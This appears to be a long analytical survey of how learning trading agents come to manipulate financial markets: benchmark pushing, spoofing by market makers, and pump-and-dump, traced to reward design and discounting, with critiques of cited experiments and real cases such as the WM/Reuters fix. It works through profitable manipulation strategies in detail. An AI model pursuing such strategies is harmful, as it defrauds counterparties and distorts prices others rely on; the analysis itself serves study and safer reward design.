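The missing 20 is a loss of efficiency. Suppose the manipulator pays 101,000 for a unit that is worth 100,000 to the manipulator and 100,400 to the background trader who sells it. The seller gains 600 and the manipulator loses 1,000. The other 400 is lost because the unit has moved to someone who values it less. In the simulations, the combined trading surplus of all eleven traders fell in the same way.

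The combined payoff of the eleven traders rose (by 80 in the table) if the manipulator's gain on the benchmark is included. But this total leaves out the other side of the contract, which the simulation does not include. That party would lose whatever the manipulator gains on the benchmark, because the contract is cash-settled. Shearer and colleagues also point to wider harms that they did not model. A distorted benchmark is less useful for hedging, and a distorted interest rate can lead banks to misprice loans.

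The background traders have no reason to avoid or stop the manipulator, whereas in spoofing the other traders in the market lose. An exchange that relied on complaints from its own traders could therefore miss benchmark manipulation. The organization that publishes the benchmark may also have little reason to act, since many benchmarks are by-products of other business and bring in little revenue.

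The result has two limits. In the simulation, every background trader is as likely to buy as to sell, so each collects some of the manipulator's overpayments. In a real market, a pension fund that only needed to buy that day would have to compete with the manipulator and might pay more. Real traders may also hold contracts tied to the same benchmark, and some of these traders would lose money from the manipulation.

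### The agent that learned

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, the background traders still use zero-intelligence strategies, but the manipulator has no programmed offset. It uses DDPG, the actor-critic method described earlier, to learn which orders raise its reward.

A single reward at the end of each run would make learning difficult, because the agent would place dozens of orders without finding out which ones had helped. Mascioli and colleagues describe a common solution in their paper on PyMarketSim, the successor to the simulator used in the University of Michigan's benchmark research. Each time the agent arrives in the market, its reward is the change in its cash plus the change in the value of its position since its last arrival. During training, the simulator values the position at the security's final underlying value, which the agent cannot see. These smaller rewards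 add up to the final payoff.

The benchmark agent's reward includes the external holding in the same way:

reward = change in trading surplus + ψ × change in the benchmark

The benchmark terms also add up to the correct total if later rewards count in full, but they may not with discounting, because early trades move a running average the most. Suppose four units have traded at 100,000 and the agent, with ψ = 40, pays 101,000 for a fifth that is worth 100,000 to it. The average rises by 200, so the agent receives 8,000 for the benchmark and loses 1,000 on the purchase. If 195 more units then trade at 100,000, the final average is only 5 points higher than if the agent had paid 100,000. The agent gives back 7,800 of the 8,000 and, before discounting, ends up 800 worse off.

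But the agent gives the money back later, when it counts for less. If γ = 0.9 and four trades take place between the agent's turns, the purchase has a discounted score of about +1,250. The agent would learn to push the benchmark early in the run even though doing so loses money. A designer can prevent this by not discounting, or by giving the benchmark reward only once, at the end.

Like the hand-coded strategy, the learned one gave up surplus in the market for a larger gain on the benchmark. The traders' combined payoff again rose while the surplus from trading fell, so anyone on the other side of the benchmark contracts would bear the loss.

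The experiment shows that an agent can discover benchmark manipulation by trial and error, without a programmer supplying the strategy, but not how easily it would do so in a real market. The agent trained against traders that base their valuations on the underlying value and never infer anything from a suspicious price. Professional traders might notice repeated overpriced bids before a fixing and raise their own prices, which would make the manipulation more expensive, though some might join in instead.

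### Was the external holding the cause?

In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) said this research had demonstrated that an AI could learn to manipulate a benchmark "given only the objective of seeking profit". This is correct in that nobody told the agent to manipulate. But its "profit" included the gain on a contract tied to the benchmark, and an agent that seeks only trading profit has a different reward. The testimony is therefore poor evidence that profit-seeking agents in general will manipulate benchmarks.

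The external holding was probably responsible. In the 2019 design, the trader makes no paper gain by pushing up the market price. It could still try to push the price up and sell at the top, but zero-intelligence traders do not follow trends and would give it little help. Without an external holding, a trader in this market has no obvious reason to keep buying at a loss.

The direct test would be to train the same agent with ψ = 0 and see whether it still moves the benchmark. The 2019 experiments do not include this run. Their baseline trader still has a holding of 40 or −40 but does not offset its prices, so the comparison measures the effect of manipulation, not of the holding. Setting ψ to zero in that model would not help, because the hand-coded rule takes the direction of its offset from the sign of ψ, and without an offset the trader cannot manipulate. The abstract of *Learning to Manipulate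 a Financial Benchmark* also describes only a manipulator with external holdings.

Training one agent with ψ = 40 and another with ψ = −40 would be a useful second test. If the first raised the benchmark and the second lowered it, the holding would have to explain the difference in direction. The run with ψ = 0 would still be needed to show whether anything else also led the agent to distort prices. Until someone reports that run, the claim that the agent manipulated only because of its holding rests on a convincing argument about the reward, without a direct experiment.

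### People with the same payoff

Human traders have faced this incentive many times. End, Haas and Leonard write in *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims in Benchmark Trading Matters* (2026) that benchmarks help price trillions of dollars in commercial contracts and that market abuse litigation often centers on claims of benchmark manipulation. In two cases the payoff closely resembled the simulated one, though regulators did not attribute the trades in either case to a learning agent.

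The first concerns the WM/Reuters currency rates, which banks and investors around the world use to value portfolios and settle contracts. At the time of the scandal, the main daily rate came from trading in a one-minute window around 4 p.m. in London. *Banging the close fix orders and price manipulation* recounts that, according to regulators, traders at some of the world's largest banks colluded to move benchmark rates over at least five years. Shearer and colleagues put the fines that US and UK regulators imposed on six banks at more than $5 billion.

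The incentive came from fix orders, in which a client asks a bank to trade at a benchmark rate that has not yet been set. If a client wants to buy euros at the fix, the bank can buy them beforehand, which pushes the rate up, and then sell them to the client at the higher rate. In the linear model, a bank that buys 100 units in ten trades and delivers them at the resulting price makes 0.25. This equals the paper gain from the earlier example, but here the bank receives it in cash, because the client takes all the units at the benchmark price and the bank never has to sell them back into the market.

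Fix orders also make manipulation hard to identify. A bank that has promised to deliver euros has to obtain them, and buying them around the fix is a normal way to limit its risk. An agent rewarded for its profit on fix orders would get the same reward whether that profit came from careful hedging or from pushing the rate.

In the second case, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order in July 2025 accusing the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. SEBI alleged that the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which supported the index, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell, and that it sold the shares and futures later in the day. For January 17, 2024, SEBI calculated a loss of about 620 million rupees on shares and futures and a profit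 of about 7.35 billion rupees on options, nearly twelve times as much. Jane Street appealed. It denied manipulating the market and described its trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which exploits price gaps between an index and its options.

If SEBI's account is right, Jane Street built its options position while the index was distorted, so its morning purchases also gave it better prices on the options. The simulated trader lacked this advantage because it starts with a fixed holding of 40 or −40. A learning agent that traded both shares and options could choose the size of its external holding. In the linear model without fees, the best profit from manipulation grows with the square of that holding, so the agent would have a strong incentive to build a large one first.

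## Rewards tied to inventory or open positions

A market maker can gain from misleading other traders without an outside contract. Its ordinary business leaves it holding shares it has to sell or owing shares it has to buy back, and designers usually include that position in its reward.

### What a market maker earns

In the order book described earlier, the highest bid is $98 and the lowest ask is $100. A market maker that buys a share at $98 and sells one at $100 earns the $2 spread. But buyers and sellers rarely arrive in matching pairs. If five people each sell a share to the market maker before anyone buys, it owns five shares that cost $490. If the mid-price then falls from $99 to $95, those shares are worth $475, and the $15 loss exceeds the $10 the market maker would have earned by selling all five at $100.

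For this reason, the reward usually combines cash, marked inventory and a penalty on the size of the position. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, uses

reward = change in (cash + q × mid-price) − αq²

where q is the number of units held after the action and α sets how strongly the designer wants to discourage large positions. Because q is squared, holding four units costs 16 times as much as holding one, and a short position costs as much as a long one.

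The change in cash plus marked inventory has two sources. The market maker earns half the spread whenever another trader fills one of its limit orders, because it has traded at a price better than the mid-price. The units it already holds also gain or lose value when the mid-price moves. It can raise its spread income by getting other traders to fill its orders more often, and it can raise the value of its inventory by pushing the price, as in the earlier example of a marked gain. The penalty encourages manipulation only indirectly, by making a quick exit valuable, since misleading orders can help the market maker exit sooner.

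### A market maker that can tilt the order book

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked whether an algorithm with this reward would learn to mislead other traders. By February 2024 the paper had a new title, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, and García Arenas's thesis contains a later version with more extensions.

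The agent in the model observes its own inventory and the imbalance of the order book:

imbalance = (volume at the best bid − volume at the best ask) / (sum of the two)

The book is buy-heavy if the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral otherwise. At each step, the agent can post a limit order to buy or sell one unit at the best price, post a large limit order to buy or sell, buy or sell one unit immediately with a market order, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

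Imbalance matters because other traders treat it as a forecast. When the book is buy-heavy, they expect the price to rise and hurry to buy, so sell orders trade sooner. García Arenas estimated these chances from Nasdaq data for April 2023 by placing hypothetical one-unit orders at the back of the recorded queue and checking whether they would have traded. The results for one second were:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
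|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple, sell order | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Apple, buy order | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Cisco, sell order | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Cisco, buy order | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy at the next step with probability 1 − κ, where κ is the chance that it fails to do so. At most one unit of the order trades. In the main model, the mid-price is equally likely to rise or fall by one tick, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore cannot push the price, and its only reasons to manipulate are to earn the spread or to escape the penalty.

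None of the agent's actions is manipulative by itself, and the designer never supplies a manipulative sequence as an option. García Arenas counts a sequence as manipulation if an agent that owns shares posts a large buy order, which tilts the order book toward the buy side, and then posts a sell order. An agent with a short position does the reverse, posting a large sell order and then a buy order.

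### Why the large order pays

Suppose a market maker owns several units of Cisco, the order book is sell-heavy, and large orders always tilt it. We can calculate the average results of two strategies from the chances in the table and García Arenas's estimates of how the book changes from second to second. If the market maker posts an ordinary sell order in each of the next four seconds, it sells 0.048 units on average. If it posts a large buy order first and ordinary sell orders in the other three seconds, it buys 0.040 units and sells 0.100. The second strategy shrinks its position by 0.060 units, compared with 0.048 for honest selling, and earns half the spread on 0.140 units instead of 0.048.

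Manipulation takes time to reduce inventory. After two seconds, the manipulating agent has bought about as much as it has sold. An agent with a heavy inventory penalty will not accept this delay or the risk of owning even more shares, but an agent with a lighter penalty will.

The example relies on the model's questionable assumption that other traders take a moment to react to the large buy order, so the order has the same 4.0% chance of trading as it would in a sell-heavy book. If they reacted at once, the chance would be closer to the 1.1% of a buy-heavy book. The agent would then buy only 0.011 units, and its position would shrink by 0.089. It would earn less from the spread than under the original assumption, but it would still earn more from the spread and reduce its position more than an honest seller.

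García Arenas also asks whether the agent benefits when somebody fills the large order. If α is low, it does, because it has bought a unit at the bid and can now sell it at a profit into a buy-heavy book. If α is higher, the extra unit is a burden, and the agent does better when the order expires. García Arenas uses the word "spoofing" only for this second case, whereas the 2023 paper applied it to both.

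In either version, the range of α at which manipulation is worthwhile shrinks to nothing as the spread approaches zero. A limit order then earns almost nothing. Because a market order is certain to trade and costs almost nothing, an agent that wants to sell uses one instead of manipulating.

### When an agent will learn to manipulate

García Arenas proves that, at some levels of α, the best policy includes manipulation if the chances of a trade vary with the imbalance in the same order as in the table and four further conditions hold:

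- In a buy-heavy book, a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order.
- In a sell-heavy book, a buy order is more likely to trade than a sell order.
- A large order makes the book tilt in its direction more often than it otherwise would, and makes the other two states less likely.
- The chance of selling in a buy-heavy book is close to the chance of buying in a sell-heavy one.

These conditions guarantee that some values of α lead an agent to manipulate when it owns shares and the order book is sell-heavy, or when it is short and the book is buy-heavy. They are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may still manipulate a market that fails one of them.

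As α rises, the best action for an agent that owns shares moves through a fixed order, though some stages may be missing: an ordinary buy order, a large buy order, a large sell order, an ordinary sell order and finally a market sale. Manipulation begins with the large buy order, so it requires some tolerance for inventory. The agent becomes less tolerant as its position grows, because going from one unit to two adds 3α to the penalty at each step, while going from four to five adds 9α.

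García Arenas derives a formula for a value of α above which manipulation is never optimal. With the estimates for Apple and five-second steps, the formula gives a penalty of about 2.2 cents for holding one unit for one step, while the agent earns only about 1.2 cents from buying a unit and selling it again. At that level the agent would never open a position, so it would stop manipulating only because it had stopped making markets. The formula is a conservative bound, so manipulation may well end at a lower α, but the proof does not establish where.

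### The test on Nasdaq data

García Arenas checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, using time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. The first two conditions held in all 18 cases. The fourth held in 17, failing only for Microsoft at half a second.

The thesis concludes that algorithms "will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's limit order book", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The test of the fourth condition assumes that a large order always tilts the book (κ = 0), but García Arenas did not measure how often one would. For most of the stocks, the third condition allows κ between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel it allows only 0.04 to 0.2, so a large order would have to work almost every time. In the Cisco example, an order that worked half the time would reduce the agent's position by about 0.03 units, less than honest selling would,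 but would still earn more from the spread.

The estimates also come from imbalances that other traders created for their own reasons, where a surplus of buy orders may reflect real demand. An imbalance created by one misleading order might attract fewer buyers, especially if it appeared repeatedly and the price failed to rise.

"Will learn" also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy. For a single market maker, García Arenas calculated that policy with policy iteration, which requires all the probabilities in advance. Q-learning can reach the same policy in theory, but the calculation does not show how long an agent would take to find it by trial and error. Manipulation remained optimal in numerical solutions of variants of the model with a fixed end to trading, a trend in the price, three price levels to choose from, or large orders of which two units could trade.

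### Two market makers

García Arenas then put two market makers in the same book. The first had an α of 0.0001 and the second, more tolerant, an α of 0.00001. Neither could see the other's inventory. A large order from one of them tilted the book toward that order's side, but when they posted large orders on opposite sides, the effects offset each other.

In one version, each used the policy that would be best if it were alone. In the other, they started from those policies and continued to learn by Q-learning while trading against each other. García Arenas repeated the learning 1,000 times and counted manipulative sequences over 50 steps. The averages for Amazon, with half-second steps, were:

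| Starting positions | First maker, fixed policy | Second maker, fixed policy | First maker, after learning | Second maker, after learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both at zero | 30.7 | 32.8 | 21.3 | 32.1 |
| Both own four units | 16.2 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| One owns four, the other is short four | 22.1 | 18.3 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

When the agents started with positions, the first agent almost stopped manipulating after learning, while the second continued. García Arenas describes this as coordination, with the first market maker taking advantage of the tilts that the second creates in the order book. The agents need not have agreed to this. The first has the stronger inventory penalty, so it has more to lose if somebody fills its large order, and it avoids that risk by letting the second tilt the book. The second loses nothing, because the model does not include competition between their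 orders.

The thesis also compares these counts with the counts for a market maker trading alone, but the printed columns for that baseline seem to be out of order. The first market maker appears twice in the same situation, with a starting position of four units, but its averages are 14.5 and 17.4. The claim that a second market maker reduces manipulation when both start with the same position is doubtful because it depends on this comparison.

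### A seller who also gains from a higher price

A tilted order book also moves the price in an earlier model. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (2020), Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang consider a trader who has to sell a block of shares before a deadline and can post sell orders, sell at once with market orders, or add large buy orders that tilt the book. They built spoofing into the model as an option and calculated when to use it, rather than training an agent.

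The trader gains from the misleading orders when

q × (price trend in a buy-heavy book − current price trend) + gain from faster sales + effect of accidental purchases > expected fine

All the terms are rates per second. The first is the revaluation of the inventory, which grows with the number of unsold shares. The third can be positive or negative, since an accidental purchase earns half the spread but leaves more shares to sell. If the book is already buy-heavy, the trader has no reason to add anything.

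Cartea and colleagues estimated the model from Intel's order book in October 2017. Market orders to buy arrived about once every 4 seconds when the book was buy-heavy and once every 21 seconds when it was sell-heavy. They simulated the sale of 30 shares within 300 seconds. Without misleading orders, the trader sold 24 shares with market orders and 6 with limit orders. With misleading orders and no fine, the trader accidentally bought between 9 and 10 extra shares, and sold 15 shares with market orders and 24 with limit orders. The misleading orders raised average revenue by $12.13, or about 40 cents a share.

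Very little of this came from better execution. In the simulation, a limit order earns 0.7 cents relative to the mid-price, including the exchange's rebate, and a market order costs 0.8 cents, including fees, so the change in the mix of orders is worth only about 27 cents. The remaining $11.86 came from the price, which ended 52 cents higher on average because the other traders kept trusting the order book for five minutes.

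The 52-cent rise is questionable, because at the price-change rates listed in the paper, the price would rise by only about 31 cents even if the book stayed buy-heavy for all 300 seconds. The gain would then be smaller, though most of it would still come from the higher price. The two models show that misleading orders can be worthwhile for the spread income alone, but that a trader with many shares to sell gains far more if the orders also move the price.

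### Damping the gain, or paying only for completed sales

An early attempt to take speculation out of the market maker's reward came from Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They left spread income alone and reduced the agent's gains from holding inventory while the price moved. In the asymmetric version, the reward is

reward = spread income + qΔp − max(0, ηqΔp)

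where Δp is the change in the mid-price and η is the share of any inventory gain that the agent gives up. Suppose that an agent owns ten shares and η is 0.6. If the price rises by 5 cents, it receives 20 cents instead of 50. If the price falls by 5 cents, it loses the full 50. When both moves are equally likely, holding the shares costs it 15 cents on average, so the damping also works as an inventory penalty.

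The damping weakens the incentive to push the price, because the agent receives only part of the gain while the price rises but bears the whole loss if its own sales push the price back down. Selling at the top does not recover the missing part, because the formula measures spread income from the mid-price at the time of the sale. However, the formula does not reduce the extra spread income that an agent can earn by tilting the book. Spooner and colleagues trained their agents on replayed order data, so their experiments cannot show how much manipulation the damping prevents. Cho used their design as a benchmark for newer learned market makers in 2026.

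Another option is to ignore open positions and reward only completed sales, as in Byrd's 2022 design. An agent can still gain by raising the price and then selling. The seller in the 2020 model has to sell everything by the deadline, so a reward for completed sales would include all the extra revenue.

A market maker that tilts the book would also keep its incentive to do so if it were rewarded only for completed sales, and discounting could strengthen that incentive. With marked inventory, the agent earns half the spread when it buys and half when it sells. With completed sales, it earns the whole spread when it sells. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.95, as in García Arenas's calculations, and that a misleading order brings a sale forward from ten steps after the purchase to five. The faster sale is worth an extra 0.09 of the spread with marked inventory and 0.18 with completed sales,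 because the agent receives the whole spread at the sale instead of half.

Rewarding only completed sales also lets an agent avoid a negative reward by never selling shares it holds at a loss, unless the designer adds an inventory penalty or values the position at the end of the episode. Marking the position to market at each step includes the loss in the reward as soon as it occurs.

There is little direct evidence on rewarding traders for completed sales. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent that had to finish with no position, and it still learned to buy first and sell at the end. But its reward credited purchases at the current price, so the experiment does not test a reward for completed sales.

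### What a stronger inventory penalty changes

An inventory penalty applies to the shares an agent holds, not the orders it posts, so a misleading order that nobody fills incurs no penalty. A stronger penalty therefore first discourages manipulation that aims for a round trip, because the agent needs somebody to fill the large order. If the agent posts that order only to sell its existing shares faster, a stronger penalty reduces its reward more when somebody fills the order, but also increases the benefit of selling those shares.

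In García Arenas's model, raising α first changes the form of manipulation and then ends it. At low values, the agent is better off if its large order trades, and at higher values it is better off if the order expires. At still higher values, it stops placing large buy orders and just sells.

The simulations suggest that moderate increases in the penalty do little to reduce manipulation. With fixed policies and no initial inventory, the market maker with the tenfold stronger penalty manipulated 30.7 times in Amazon and 40.9 times in Cisco, compared with 32.8 and 41.0 for the other. Both agents traded in the same book and could benefit from each other's tilts, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, but it shows no sign of a large one. After learning, the agent with the stronger penalty did manipulate less, partly because it still benefited from the other agent's tilting of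 the book.

The inventory penalty was also small compared with the gain from misleading orders in the 2020 simulation. Those orders raised revenue by $12.13, while the penalty would come to about $1.60 if the trader's position shrank steadily from 30 shares to 15 before a final sale. A much stronger penalty would make the trader sell quickly with market orders, leaving little time to benefit from a higher price, but it would also make honest sellers trade faster and at higher cost.

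Although a stronger inventory penalty limits a market maker's risk, it is therefore a poor way to prevent manipulation. It may even move an agent closer to the US legal definition of spoofing, which is based on intent to cancel, because an agent with a moderately strong penalty is the one that does better when its large order never trades.

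## Rewards for trading profit alone: pushing the price and selling

An agent rewarded only for the cash it makes on completed round trips has no outside contract to benefit from and no open position to mark up. In the linear model, it does best not to push the price. Manipulation can become profitable if small trades move the price more per unit than large ones, or if other traders buy because the price has risen. Researchers have trained algorithms in simulated markets of both kinds.

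### Many small purchases, a few large sales

Tsaknaki and colleagues changed one part of the linear model. A trade of v units now moves the market price by

θ|v|^δ, with δ = 0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Execution still costs κv per unit, with θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003 as before. An exponent of 0.1 makes the size of a trade almost irrelevant. One unit moves the price by 0.0001, ten units move it by 0.000126, and a thousandth of a unit still moves it by 0.00005. The trader has 21 steps, can trade up to 15 units at each, and must finish with no position.

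Suppose the trader buys u units at each of the first 20 steps and sells all 20u at the last. Let m be the price rise that each purchase causes. The first purchase takes place at the starting price, the second at m above it, and the twentieth at 19m above it, so together they cost 190um more than the units were worth at the start. The sale takes place with the price 20m higher and brings in 400um more. The difference is 210um, or 0.021u^1.1. Execution costs are 0.126u², which leaves

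expected profit = 0.021u^1.1 − 0.126u²

The best u is about 0.07 units, for a profit of 0.00051. Above about 0.137 units per step, the trader loses money.

The final sale causes 95% of the execution costs, so it pays to spread it out. A lemma in the paper covers every strategy that buys at one constant speed for n steps and sells at another for the remaining T − n:

expected profit = Au^(1+δ) − Bu²

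A = (θn/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1)(n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κnT/(T − n)

For a given n, the best purchase is u = [(1 + δ)A/(2B)]^(1/(1−δ)). There is no formula for the best n, but with 21 steps it is easy to try them all. The best is 18:

| Steps buying | Steps selling | Units bought per step | Units sold per step | Expected profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1 | 0.070 | 1.41 | 0.00051 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.134 | 1.27 | 0.00088 |
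| 18 | 3 | 0.184 | 1.10 | 0.00104 |

In the last case, the 18 purchases raise the price by about 0.0015 and the three sales lower it by only 0.0003. The price stays up after the trader leaves because the model includes no one who might think it too high and sell.

### The trained agent and its competitors

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a DDPG agent in this market for 500 episodes. The agent observed its inventory, the step number and the price, but was not told how trades move the price. It settled on buying for 20 steps, and the rules then forced it to sell everything at the last step.

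The researchers compared it with a trader who knew the form of the model but had to estimate θ, κ and δ. This trader observed 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each split into equal pieces, estimated the three numbers by regression, and then computed the best strategy as if the estimates were exact. Two other strategies used the true values. One was the two-speed strategy, and the other was the best sequence that a numerical search found from 500 random starting points. Each strategy traded in 1,000 new simulations, and the researchers repeated the fitting procedure 100 times.

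The table gives the average profit at three levels of volatility, the typical random price change per step. The t-statistic, in brackets, is the average divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 or more is conventionally considered significant.

| Strategy | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained agent | 0.0005 (3.26) | 0.0005 (2.34) | 0.0011 (0.83) |
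| Two speeds, true values | 0.0013 (2.39) | 0.0014 (1.75) | 0.0032 (0.70) |
| Numerical search, true values | 0.0023 (2.22) | 0.0025 (1.58) | 0.0048 (0.54) |
| Model fitted on 500 orders | −0.1071 | −0.2562 | −0.5942 |
| Model fitted on 5,000 orders | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.4082 |

At the middle level, the agent made a small but significant profit, while the model fitted on 500 orders lost money. At the lowest level, the model fitted on 5,000 orders earned more than the agent. At the highest level, no strategy made a significant profit.

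The paper's text claims more significant successes at the middle level than its table supports. It counts the model fitted on 5,000 orders, although only 5% of the repetitions gave a significant result, which is about what chance alone would produce. It also counts the two-speed strategy, whose p-value was 0.07.

The agent's higher t-statistic at the middle level doesn't mean it found a better strategy. The strategy found by numerical search earned five times as much on average, but it held a larger position, so its results varied more. A trader can often raise the t-statistic in this market by trading less, because execution costs fall faster than the gain from moving the price.

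The fitted models probably lost so much because they underestimated execution costs. With 500 orders at the highest volatility, the standard error of the κ estimate was 0.0017, more than five times the true value. A trader who believes that execution is almost free will trade as much as the rules allow, and trading 15 units at every step costs about 1.4. A cautious person would not trade so much on such a poor estimate. The agent also had an advantage because its reward deducted the exact execution cost of every trade.

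### How much did the agent discover?

The paper gives the agent's reward at each step as

reward = Sv − κv²

where S is the market price and v the number of units bought, negative for a sale. In cash terms, the first term has the wrong sign, because a purchase costs money. The agent instead receives credit for the price of every unit it buys. At any price above 0.009, the purchase that maximizes this reward exceeds the limit of 15 units. The formula therefore favors buying at every step, whether or not buying moves the price.

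Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of trade comes from the formula. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell during the first 20 steps instead. Buying first and selling first are equally profitable in this market, so an agent guided by profit alone would have no reason to prefer either.

The forced sale at the end should cancel the credit for the purchases, but discounting lets the agent keep part of it. With γ = 0.99, buying a unit at a price of 1 earns a credit of 1 now, and selling it at the same price 20 steps later subtracts only 0.82. The remaining 0.18 is about 360 times the agent's average profit from manipulation. Reversing the sign does not solve this problem, because the agent then gets the same artificial gain by selling first and buying back later.

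The rules, rather than the learned policy, caused the exit. The policy did not start selling before the last step, although spreading the sale over the last three steps could have doubled the expected profit.

The spread of the agent's results is consistent with purchases of roughly 0.05 units per step, which would give an expected profit of about 0.00045. That size is well inside the profitable range, which covers less than 1% of the sizes the agent could choose. The printed reward does not explain why the trades were so small. An agent that bought 15 units in equal pieces and sold them all at once would lose about 0.056, and the agent may have learned from the cost of large trades. Its average trade did shrink during training, but part of that decline would have happened anyway, because the algorithm adds random noise to each action and gradually reduces that noise.

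The experiment shows that a reinforcement-learning agent can end up manipulating a price at a profit. It is much weaker evidence that the agent learned that manipulation was profitable. A useful control would be to train the same agent with δ = 1, where every round trip loses money and the best policy is not to trade. If it still bought for 20 steps, the curved price response would not be the cause of its behavior. A second control would reward the agent only for its final cash, without discounting, and let it decide when to close its position.

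### What volatility prevents

Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that high volatility prevents a trader from exploiting the opportunity. This is clearly true of the fitted models, because the noise ruins their estimates, but the table suggests it is not true of the agent. The standard deviation of the agent's profit was about 2.6 times the volatility at all three levels, which suggests that it held nearly the same position each time. Either the noise made little difference to what the agent learned, or the researchers tested the same trained agent at every level.

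As in the linear model, higher volatility makes the expected profit of the same trades harder to detect but does not reduce it. With an expected profit of 0.00045, the agent would need about 1,200 test runs at the middle volatility level before its average was two standard errors above zero, and about 37,000 at the highest. The researchers ran 1,000. The lack of a significant profit at the highest level therefore does not show that the agent had stopped manipulating, or that its strategy had become unprofitable on average.

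The same arithmetic applies during training to an agent that learns only from its results. Even at the middle volatility level, 500 training episodes were too few to show from final cash alone that the strategy was profitable. An algorithm that observes the price at every step can learn more from each episode. But at the highest volatility, 10,500 steps would be enough to estimate the average effect of a trade only to within about 0.00016, which is larger than the effect itself. If the agent was trained at that level and still learned the same strategy, it is very unlikely to have done so by measuring its own effect on the price.

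The same problem arises with real orders. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) analyzed 29,509 large orders that Citigroup executed in US shares between December 2001 and June 2003. Their equations typically explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes and costs, but with so many orders they could still estimate average impact fairly precisely.

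The simulation gives its agent a clearer signal than the Citigroup data would. Tsaknaki and colleagues chose ratios of volatility to impact that match the averages in the Citigroup sample, where an order lasted 0.39 days, moved the price permanently by 0.01% and had a temporary cost of 0.03%. Those figures describe whole orders, but the simulation applies them at each of 21 steps. Over 21 purchases, the impact adds up almost in full, while the random price changes partly cancel and grow only by a factor of about 4.6. Even at the highest volatility, the impact of a series of purchases therefore stands out from the noise several times more clearly than that of the average order in the sample. Lowering the volatility to 0.003, where the agent made its significant profit, increases that advantage by a further factor of 5.6.

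### How curved is real price impact?

The profit also depends heavily on the exponent. Almgren and colleagues estimated an exponent for permanent impact of 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, and could not reject proportional impact (an exponent of 1). Putting other exponents into the two-speed formula, with everything else unchanged, gives:

| Exponent δ | Best expected profit |
|---|---:|
| 0.1, the value in the simulation | 0.00104 |
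| 0.5, a square root | 0.00006 |
| 0.691, two standard errors below the Citigroup estimate | 0.0000009 |
| 0.891, the Citigroup estimate | less than 0.000000000000001 |

At the Citigroup estimate, the best strategy would trade less than a millionth of a unit per step. No exchange would accept such orders, and any fee would wipe out the profit.

This comparison doesn't settle the matter. Almgren and colleagues measured the price half an hour after a whole order was complete, while Tsaknaki and colleagues justify their curve with studies of the immediate response to single trades. That immediate response is often strongly curved, but part of it fades, and the simulation makes all of it permanent. In the Citigroup study, Almgren and colleagues also preferred proportional impact partly because it rules out profitable round trips and partly because it made the model simpler.

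An impact curve fitted only to whole orders does not show whether an agent could profit from a round trip. In *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, each small trade moves the price in proportion to its size, but the effect per unit shrinks as the trader's total grows. The explanation is that other participants notice the order, expect more volume, and add orders of their own. The price then depends only on how much the trader has bought in total. If the first 100 units raise the price by 0.01, they do so whether the trader buys them one at a time or in ten blocks, and selling them in pieces of any size brings the price back to where it started. Buying in small pieces and selling in large ones therefore no longer works, even though the impact of a whole order can still grow with the square root of its size.

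### Traders who follow the price

In the second kind of market, the profit comes from other people's reactions, an idea that predates learning traders. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) summarizes a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues in which speculators buy on good news because they know the initial rise will attract traders who buy whatever has recently gone up. In the model, these later buyers keep the price above the asset's underlying value.

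*Does an Artificial Intelligence Perform Market Manipulation With Its Own Discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether an algorithm would find such a strategy on its own. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate strategies, then combines and randomly alters the best to produce the next generation. Unlike Q-learning or DDPG, it does not need to work out which action led to which reward. In an artificial market that included trend-following traders, the best strategy the algorithm found was a pump-and-dump, which bought until the rising price attracted the trend followers and then sold to them.

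When its trades had no effect on prices, as in a simple backtest, the algorithm did not manipulate the market. This control, which the DDPG experiment lacks, shows that the strategy depended on moving the price. It does not show how much of the profit came from the trend followers, because without price impact they had nothing to follow. The result also comes from a single run of the whole model in one artificial market, which is weak support for Mizuta's conclusion that regulators may need to require builders of trading systems to prevent this behavior.

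Ohashi (2022), in *A Model of Financial Market Control*, isolates the role of the trend followers more cleanly, with equations and no learning. Price impact is proportional, so the shape of the curve cannot be a source of profit. A speculator buys one unit in the first period and sells it in the second. Momentum traders respond to the first price rise by buying M units in the second period, when all orders trade at the same price. In the notation used above, the speculator's profit is

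θ − 2κ + κM

Without momentum traders, M is zero and the speculator profits only if κ is less than θ/2, as in the linear model. With θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the speculator loses 0.0005. If momentum traders buy two units, the speculator instead gains 0.0001. To break even, the speculator needs them to buy about 1.67 units, considerably more than the speculator bought.

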